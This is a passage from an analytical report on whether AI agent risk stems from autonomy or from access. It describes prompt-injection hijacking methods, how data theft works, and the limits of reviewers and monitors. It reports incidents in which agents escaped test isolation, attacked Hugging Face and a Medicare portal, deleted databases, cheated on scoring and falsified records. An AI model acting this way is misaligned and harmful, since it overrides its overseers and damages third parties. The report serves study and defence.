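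METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with data from inside AI companies. Estimates that extend METR's results to newer models using a general capability index are 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. A manager can't infer an agent's reliability in the office from its score on software tasks, though models may be improving quickly on messy work too.

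### Longer jobs for better agents

With a given model, the longer an agent works without checks, the more mistakes go unnoticed. A better model makes fewer mistakes on jobs of any length, so the same unattended job becomes safer, though the manager may not keep giving it the same job.

Suppose a manager gives 10-step jobs to an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps. About one in ten jobs will contain a mistake. If a new model cuts the error rate to 0.1% and the jobs stay the same, only about one in 100 will contain a mistake. But if the manager starts to delegate 100-step jobs, the share with a mistake returns to about one in ten.

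Whether longer jobs cancel the gain in accuracy depends on how much harm a mistake does. In 1,000 steps of work, the old agent makes about ten mistakes and the new one makes about one, however the manager divides the work. If every mistake costs $50, the company is much better off with the new agent. If a mistake ruins the whole job, the old agent spoils about ten small jobs and the new one spoils about one job that is ten times as large, so the company loses nearly the same amount of work. If the manager also gives the new agent ten times as much work, it will also make about ten mistakes.

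Some users seem to delegate more as agents improve. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show that the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in a little over three months, roughly the same pace of growth as METR's horizons. We would expect this if these users used the whole improvement to delegate longer tasks. But the figures cover only the longest turns, measure the agent's working time rather than the time a person would need, and don't include how often the work was wrong. They make it plausible that longer delegation offsets part of the gain in accuracy, but they can't show that it offsets all of it.

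## Privacy and security: autonomy or access

Suppose a stranger emails the rental company and, in text hidden from the manager, claims that the manager wants every password-reset email forwarded to an outside address. The email agent reads the message overnight and forwards the reset emails, and by morning the stranger can log in to the company's accounts. The attack depends both on the agent's autonomy, since it can send mail without approval, and on its access to the mailbox and to outside addresses.

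Mitchell and colleagues expect privacy and security to suffer as autonomy rises, but access may cause more of the harm.

### How a hostile email takes over an agent

The stranger's attack is a prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the stranger's email as one text, and can't reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a command in its database. Security researchers also call the attack agent hijacking when planted text makes an agent carry out an attacker's task.

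Even a system with no tools can do harm this way. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes phishing emails that also contained hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary could still present it as urgent. Another email, an invoice, contained hidden instructions to list a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details, so an employee might send the money to the attacker. A summariser is at the lowest level of the Hugging Face scale, yet its creators don't count security among the risks that exist at every level.

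### Fixed tools and new code

The Hugging Face paper relies on developers to block breaches at the four levels below full autonomy, where an agent can't write new code. But government tests cited in the paper show that fixed tools alone give little protection. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests put an agent in simulated settings for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, each with its own set of tools. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the office setting. Testers then developed new attacks for the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rate rose to 81% on tasks they had held back.

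CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately. The agent carried them out 57% of the time on average, and 80% of the time if the attacker could try 25 times. One task, downloading and running a malicious program, needed a command line, so it is better evidence about agents at the top of the scale. Others needed only ordinary tools. One used calendar and email functions to find everyone the user was meeting that day and send each a phishing email with their name in it.

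Mitchell and colleagues could reply that a developer who supplies those functions can also stop the agent from emailing outsiders, but an agent that arranges site visits has to email them. Even a developer who knows every function an agent will use may not foresee what a stranger's text will make the agent do with them.

Developers also make mistakes in code they fully control. Anthropic limited which web addresses its Claude chat assistant could open, to prevent data theft. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher had found a gap in this rule and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. The assistant leaked this information through a ready-made web tool, without writing any code. Anthropic said it had already found the gap, and it has since closed it.

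An agent that can run code can still get around a limit that would hold if it had only fixed tools. By default, Google's programming tool Antigravity blocks its file-reading tools from opening certain files in a project. In a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, planted text led the agent to look for secret keys in one of those files. When the file-reading tools were blocked, the agent read the file through a general command line. This is the kind of unforeseen breach the Hugging Face paper warns about. Willison suggests that companies can limit the damage by giving coding agents keys only to test accounts with strict spending limits.

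In a large public competition, hijacking attempts succeeded less often against coding agents than against agents with ready-made tools. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Attackers hijacked every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents with ready-made tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

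The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios, based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training. The rates also don't measure severity. A hijacked coding agent might put a backdoor into software that thousands of people use, while a hijacked email agent might hide one message about a deadline. The competition therefore provides no evidence that fixed tools make hijacking rarer, but hijacking could still do more damage when the agent writes code.

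Newer models are much harder to hijack, though their resistance still depends on the setting. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios against the later Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

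The choice of model can affect the risk of hijacking more than the agent's autonomy does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. When an automated check reviewed the agent's actions, no attacks succeeded against three Claude models, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the check, the rates were 0.09% for the latest Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The latest Claude models were therefore hijacked far less often without the check than GPT-5.6 Sol was with it.

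### The three ingredients of data theft

Willison argues that an attacker needs three things together to steal data through an agent: private data that the agent can read, untrusted content such as a stranger's email, and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Suppose the manager gives an agent new connections one at a time, without changing how closely anyone supervises it:

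| Connection added | What the agent now has | Can a hostile email steal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' files | Private data | No |
| Incoming mail | Private data and untrusted content | No, though it can distort a summary |
| Sending mail to anyone | Private data, untrusted content and a way out | Yes |

The risk of theft stays at zero for the first two steps, then jumps when the last missing ingredient is added, whichever one that is. If the manager then removes the agent's ability to send mail, the risk returns to zero, even if the agent still works all night without supervision.

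The jump can come at almost any point on the five-level scale. A system limited to tool calls has all three ingredients if its developer lets it read tenants' files, read incoming mail and send replies. The isolated invoice agent is at the top of the scale but cannot send anything out.

Software companies often apply the same reasoning when they fix their products. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had found such flaws, and says the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. OpenAI offers a similar fix as a setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. Willison (2026) welcomed the design, partly because it depends on fixed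 rules rather than on another AI model that an attacker might fool.

In this mode, hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Users also lose some useful features, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* page. If a user has to look up live prices that the agent used to find, the setting can reduce the agent's autonomy a little as well as its access.

It is also hard to find every way information can get out. Willison points out that it can leave when a program loads an image or a user clicks a link. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and researchers showed that opening such a message could leak the user's files.

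The three ingredients explain data theft, but an attacker can do other damage without all three. In one of the competition's scenarios, planted text told an agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user could then miss the deadline, even though no data had left the company. This attack needed only untrusted content and one form of access, permission to change the mailbox.

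Once theft is possible, autonomy affects how often it happens. Suppose the company receives 100 hostile emails a year, the agent follows the instructions in 1% of them, and a reviewer who checks every outgoing message stops 60% of the thefts:

| Agent | Expected thefts a year with the reviewer | Expected thefts a year without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Can't send information out | 0 | 0 |
| Can email anyone | 0.4 | 1 |
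| Can email anyone, with a model that follows 0.1% of hostile emails | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Removing the reviewer makes theft two and a half times as likely if the agent can email anyone, but makes no difference if it can't send information out.

### What autonomy adds

A person who has to approve each message might notice that a stranger is about to receive dozens of password-reset emails. If the agent works alone overnight, nobody can notice until the emails have gone. But even people who are present don't always notice. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to see only an agent's final reply, and that the full record of its actions is often too long to check.

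In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers had to approve or refuse an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If the reviewer in the example stopped only 13.6% of attempted thefts, the company would expect 0.86 thefts a year instead of 0.4, little better than having no reviewer.

Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but stresses that it missed 11% of the commands. Willison also doubts that the check could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project, and would rather find useful ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

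Autonomy can also bring the three ingredients together. With a router, a developer decides in advance which text the system handles with which data. A multi-step agent might open a contractor's website and the tenants' files in the same job because its plan included both. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, argue that agents are more exposed to prompt injection than chatbots with web search, because they fetch material from several sources, use one tool after another and act with less oversight. The manager may have granted every permission without expecting the agent to use them together. A developer could prevent the dangerous combination by turning off outgoing mail whenever the agent has read something from outside, but that would again limit access.

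The argument that autonomy itself affects risk, apart from access, is clearest when agents write to each other. Li and colleagues warn that one hijacked agent can put instructions into messages that other agents read. Suppose each hijacked agent writes to five others, and 30% of those follow the planted instructions. Each hijacking then causes 1.5 more on average, so the attack spreads. If reviewers stop 60% of the messages, each hijacking causes 0.6 more and the attack dies out. If they stop 13.6%, each causes about 1.3 more and the attack keeps spreading. Better supervision could therefore keep an attack from spreading widely without changing what each agent can access.

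Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, argue that autonomy changes the kind of risk as well as its size. They describe five levels of their own, each of which they consider a "qualitative shift" from the one below:

| Level in the survey | What the agent can do | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Follow predefined scripts or rules | Low risk, because its behaviour is so limited |
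| Consultant | Remember some context and plan specific tasks | Prompt injection and misuse of ambiguous requests |
| Collaborator | Plan, act and adapt in a loop, using outside tools | Tool misuse, instability over long jobs and memory poisoning |
| Reflective agent | Revise its own strategies and coordinate with other agents | Exploiting flaws in its own goals, and errors that reinforce themselves |
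| Value-aligned agent | Pursue lasting goals in many fields, in line with human values | Cooperative behaviour that hides different goals |

Memory poisoning shows why the kind of risk matters. A hostile email might cause an agent to save a note that a supplier has a new bank account. The manager reviews that day's outgoing messages and finds nothing wrong, but three weeks later the agent pays the attacker. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days that July, using methods that included memory poisoning. Su and colleagues argue that filtering an agent's inputs can't deal with such risks by itself. If so, a company that moves to a more autonomous agent may need new protections even if its expected losses stay the same.

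But the survey's levels add memory, tools and planning along with independence from people. A supervised chatbot can also have memory, and the Claude assistant in the July 2026 demonstration had access to memories of the user's past conversations. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that adding components creates weaknesses than that reducing supervision does. It also lists known weaknesses without measuring how often each one causes harm, so it can't show that total risk rises from one level to the next.

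### Privacy and people who never agreed

An agent can harm someone's privacy even when nobody attacks it. Suppose a tenant emails the office about an illness to explain a late rent payment. A week later, the agent asks a plumber to visit early and gives the illness as the reason. This leak required private data and a way to send it, but no hostile text. Li and colleagues distinguish such accidental exposure from deliberate theft. The agent could also harm the tenant's privacy without sending anything outside the company, by combining late payments, complaints and medical details into a profile that any employee can read.

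Autonomy plays a larger part in these examples, because the agent selected and combined the information without anyone asking it to. A reviewer might have removed the mention of the illness from the message to the plumber. But the agent also had access it didn't need, because it could have arranged the repair without reading about the tenant's rent.

The tenant never agreed to the agent's use and may not know that it exists. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate information without the consent of the people involved. Their general claim, however, is about the control a user gives up, and the user may not be the person who gets hurt. Researchers showed in September 2025 that Salesforce's agent could leak the email addresses of a business's potential customers, and that Notion's could leak a client list. In CAISI's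 phishing task, the targets' only connection to the agent was a meeting in someone else's calendar.

If the rental company has 300 tenants, one leaked file could expose all of them, and they had no say in whether the company used an agent. The manager may lose nothing, so a manager who considers only their own risk is likely to give the agent too much access and too little supervision.

Requiring approval gives control back to the manager, but not to the tenants. The manager might approve the message to the plumber without noticing that it mentions the illness, or might see no reason to remove it. Limits on access can protect tenants even if the manager is careless. An agent that books repairs can work from an address, a description of the fault and a list of free times. However little supervision it has, it can't pass on a tenant's medical details if it never receives them.

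## Safety: what the record of deployed agents shows

Mitchell and colleagues rate safety risk as rising with autonomy, but they did not count any accidents that agents had caused. Anthropic has since published data on what its customers' agents do, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had taken harmful actions on other people's systems.

### Autonomy and risk in nearly a million actions

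Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Customers' agents made them through Anthropic's API, the connection that lets other companies build its models into their own software. Anthropic's model Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following a person's explicit instructions, and a high one that it seemed to be operating independently. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

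| What the agents were doing | Average autonomy | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking automatically that a system was working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
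| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary software | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The clearest contrast is between checking systems and handling chemicals. An agent that moves sodium could start a fire by mistake even though it follows close instructions, while the mistakes of an agent that checks a system all night without anyone watching will rarely matter much. Only the last group in the table scores high on both autonomy and risk.

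Anthropic chose these groups for their extreme scores, so they don't represent the whole sample. Across all the groups, most actions were low-risk, while autonomy varied widely. Few groups combined high autonomy with high risk.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be in the loop for 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

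The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's work and found that Claude was nearly always right when it identified no human involvement, but sometimes identified involvement where there was none. However, the figure could also miss some involvement, because a customer might review an agent's work later, in a part of its software that Anthropic can't see.

### Why the scores don't refute the claim

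People choose which jobs to hand over, which may explain why some of the most autonomous agents do some of the safest work. A laboratory has good reason to supervise an agent that moves reactive chemicals, so the danger of the job may explain the agent's low autonomy. This agent is less autonomous than one that runs system checks, and its work is riskier, but the risk could still rise sharply if the laboratory stopped supervising it.

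People sometimes supervise agents less closely on harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and complex tasks may come from experienced users, who supervise less. A complex task isn't necessarily dangerous, but mistakes in it may be harder to find.

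The risk scores also measure the harm that could happen, whether or not it did, and are closer to worst-case harm than to expected harm. An agent that loses money on every cryptocurrency trade could get the same score as one that makes a profit, because the possible loss is the same.

A low average can also hide rare dangers. If 99 system checks scored 1 for risk and one scored 10, the average would be 1.09, which rounds to the 1.1 in the table. Anthropic's figures don't imply that such a high-risk action occurred, but the average doesn't rule it out.

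Finally, the scores depend on Claude's judgement of one tool call at a time. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score and treats the results as rough comparisons. Claude could use the surrounding conversation, but Anthropic couldn't reconstruct how separate calls fitted together into a longer job. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. It believes many of the riskiest groups were security tests, so the agents that hid code to steal access keys may not have stolen anything.

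The study is better evidence about how people use agents than about the effects of autonomy. It suggests that, in early 2026, Anthropic's customers were not yet letting agents do their most dangerous work with little oversight. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic expects riskier uses to become more common as other industries adopt agents.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

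Anthropic followed whole sessions in Claude Code and found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

These users stopped approving each action and interrupted the agent more often. A user who is watching can still interrupt a long job that is going wrong, but can't prevent a deletion that takes half a second. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Whether watching protects people better than approving depends on how well users do each.

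Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. Still, agents with the same permissions can differ in autonomy depending on how often they ask for help instead of guessing.

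The growth in long unattended runs came from a small share of uses. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled, while the median turn stayed around 45 seconds. The cutoff then fell somewhat after mid-January 2026, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and the new users gave the agent smaller tasks.

The most direct evidence that more autonomy can accompany better work comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Other improvements therefore more than offset any harm the added autonomy did to results on these tasks.

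But the fall in interventions may not have caused the improvement. Better models could have raised the success rate and given staff fewer reasons to step in. The results might have been better still if staff had kept intervening as often. A successful task can also be unsafe, as when an agent finishes a program that works but contains a security flaw. And Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, just as it judged the risk of the tool calls.

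### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents are evidence of actual harm, but their causes can be hard to separate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends examining an agent's tools and written reasoning as well as the model. In one example, a user gave an agent remote access to a computer, and the agent made so many changes that the computer became unusable. The model made the bad decisions, but it could carry them out only because the agent had that access.

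The largest incident of 2026 began in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but let them use an internal service for installing software. That service was connected to the internet, and the agents found flaws in it that gave them internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents took full control of one of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

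Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had produced them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

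Autonomy mattered because nobody was in a position to stop the agents early. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Containment and access also mattered, since the attack required a way onto the internet.

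The models' conduct probably mattered most. In a later test of the same kind, OpenAI found that running the models with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems more than 100-fold. Even during the attack, some agents read the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to take part. Agents that work unattended can therefore differ greatly in how much danger they pose.

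The incident also supports the Hugging Face researchers' strongest argument against full autonomy, that agents that write code can cause unforeseen breaches. OpenAI had tested its isolated machines, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. A company that relies on containment to make a code-writing agent safe has to allow for flaws it doesn't know about.

That argument is strongest for agents like these, which were very good at finding security flaws, worked on a task that required attacking software, and ran with reduced safeguards. It is weaker for the isolated agent that sorts old invoices.

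### Other incidents and their causes

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed the portal's access controls. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

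The agent's conduct again seems to have mattered most, because health research is a good reason to visit a statistics portal but not to bypass its controls. Narrower access, such as a downloaded copy of the public statistics, could have prevented the breach. The harm may have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that investigators did not at that stage believe the agent had accessed personal information. The same conduct on a system that held patients' records could have been far more damaging.

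The Australian public learned of the breach only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in the response. Slow disclosure can add to the harm, because a system's owner can't fix the weakness or warn anyone until it knows about the breach.

Containment was the main failure in a set of cases at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner built the tests in all the cases. Human approval might not have helped, because a reviewer who also believed the targets were simulated would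 have had no reason to refuse.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated system Anthropic has added that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent tests of unreleased models and found that models had made use of several configuration errors. But in tests that ran inside its own containment software, it found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden outside systems.

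Many of the conditions in these cases, including the missing safeguards, existed because the agents were being tested. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers the incident closest to everyday use, in which several developers reported that the model had deleted important files and entire databases without authorisation. Autonomy probably contributed more to this incident than to the others. The agents needed access rights to delete data, but a request for confirmation would have given a person the chance to refuse, as in OWASP's example of a system that deletes a user's documents. A backup would have limited the loss in either case.

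### Counting incidents without a denominator

Incident counts are a poor measure of danger without a count of the agents in use. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 reports from users. An AI model classified 121 of them as severe and about 79% as negligible or minor, according to the site's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*. But the reports are unverified, and the site doesn't count the tasks that went well. A developer who loses a database is also much more likely to post about it than one whose agent fixes a bug as requested.

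Lists compiled by experts are selective too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. METR took 18 of the list's incidents from its own tests but left out some of the cheating it had found. The list is more useful for learning what agents can do than for estimating how often they do it.

The count also depends on what companies choose to disclose. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a conventional security breach. More reporting of such misbehaviour would raise the number of known incidents even if agents behaved no worse. Agents can also falsify the record itself. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts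 they examined, though all the falsifications they noticed were small experiments. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence, even though that model had taken part in the attack.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and such totals are rarely available for calculating a rate. Four cases would be about one in 120 million. But this isn't an accident rate for agents in general, because the search looked for only one kind of event. Any transcripts in which the model had no tools would also lower the rate without providing evidence about how agents behave.

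The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5% of them. The first figure measures how agents behaved after finding the message board, and the second how common the attack was across the whole experiment. A small share of the agents was enough to cause serious harm because they worked together.

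To test whether autonomy raises risk, researchers would need to know the total number of actions agents take at each level of autonomy. Suppose they found 100 harmful actions among customers' agents, 50 with a person in the loop and 50 without. If 73% of all actions involve a person, the rate of harm is 2.7 times as high when nobody is involved. If Claude has overestimated human involvement and the true share is 60%, the rate is only 1.5 times as high. Even with a perfect count, researchers would need to adjust for the stakes of each job.

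### How much depends on the model

A test that gives every model the same tasks avoids some of these problems. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

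The results for 20 models range from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. The last column below shows how much cheating would get past a reviewer who caught 60% of it, an assumed figure:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs with cheating that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 25.1% |

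In these scenarios, the choice of model matters far more than this reviewer does. A company using Gemini 3.8 Flash would need a reviewer who caught nearly 99% of the cheating to match GPT-6.2 Astra working alone. A rule based only on autonomy would rate the supervised agent as safer, even if its reviewer caught far less.

The reviewer reduces cheating in every row of the table, so the results are still compatible with the claim that removing a reviewer raises risk when all else is equal. But the same step in autonomy could be almost harmless with one model and reckless with another. Removing the reviewer adds about half a run with unnoticed cheating per 100 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 38 per 100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

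Gray Swan didn't vary the amount of human supervision, so its results can't show how large the effect of autonomy is in practice. Its estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be explained by this imprecision.

Cheating also isn't always harmful, since an agent that fools a scoring program may waste only a researcher's time. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that the same tendency will matter more when the stakes are higher. The August 2026 Anthropic research that Faisal describes gives this concern some support, because models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

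Instructions can change how often a model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more when told not to. Better instructions can therefore reduce the risk without reducing autonomy, but developers still need containment. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government institute UK AISI, likewise reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do.

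Other agents can change a model's behaviour too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated when they could see that the teammate's work had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

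A model that scores well when tested alone may behave much worse in a group. A company could therefore raise the risk by letting its agents read each other's work, even if the model and the people supervising it stayed the same.

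## Whether a supervising person lowers the risk

The advice to keep some control over agents depends on a person noticing a system's mistakes and stopping them. Supervision lowers the risk only if the person prevents more harm than they add, as in the example of the email agent's reviewer. People have supervised missile-warning systems, power plants, aircraft and cars for decades, so there is evidence about how well they do it.

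### The nuclear false alarms

Mitchell and colleagues support the assumption with a nuclear false alarm. In 1980, they write, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing warning systems. The paper's footnote cites UPI (2019), but that article is mainly about a false alarm on 9 November 1979 and mentions the 1980 alarms only in passing. Officials received reports of more than 2,000 missiles in both years, which may explain the mix-up.

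The two alarms had different causes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), attributes the 1979 alarm to simulated data that entered the computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. It attributes the alarm of 3 June 1980 to a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. The equipment's messages normally had zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip changed some zeros to 2s at random.

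| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Data from a simulated attack entered the live warning system | A chip corrupted messages between command posts |
| Where the false attack appeared | NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon | Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, but not NORAD |
| Military response | Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president | Bomber crews started their engines, and a command plane took off in the Pacific |
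| Main evidence that it was false | Other warning systems reported no launches | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |

The paper's description fits June 1980, so its date is right and its footnote is wrong. The cause of the 1979 alarm is less clear. UPI reports that an officer loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls that version a distortion, because software being tested on NORAD's computers had somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had made the error. People may therefore have caused the 1979 alarm as well as discovered that it was false.

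In June 1980, people recognised the error because they had information that didn't pass through the faulty chip. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, explains that the boards showing the computer's output also showed readings from the warning sensors. Because no sensor readings matched the output, duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. According to Hart and Goldwater, two other clues were that the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack and that different command posts were seeing different numbers.

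The staff didn't respond perfectly. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, ordered crews within two minutes to start their engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, but Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 17 minutes. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. After these incidents, the officer had to compare NORAD's messages with the sensors before alerting the crews under most conditions.

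Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irreversible action. The US government's auditor, GAO, was less reassured and told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, similarly argued, according to the National Security Archive, that the same false alarm could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a real Soviet missile test. People would then have had weaker evidence for dismissing the alarm, or been more ready to believe it.

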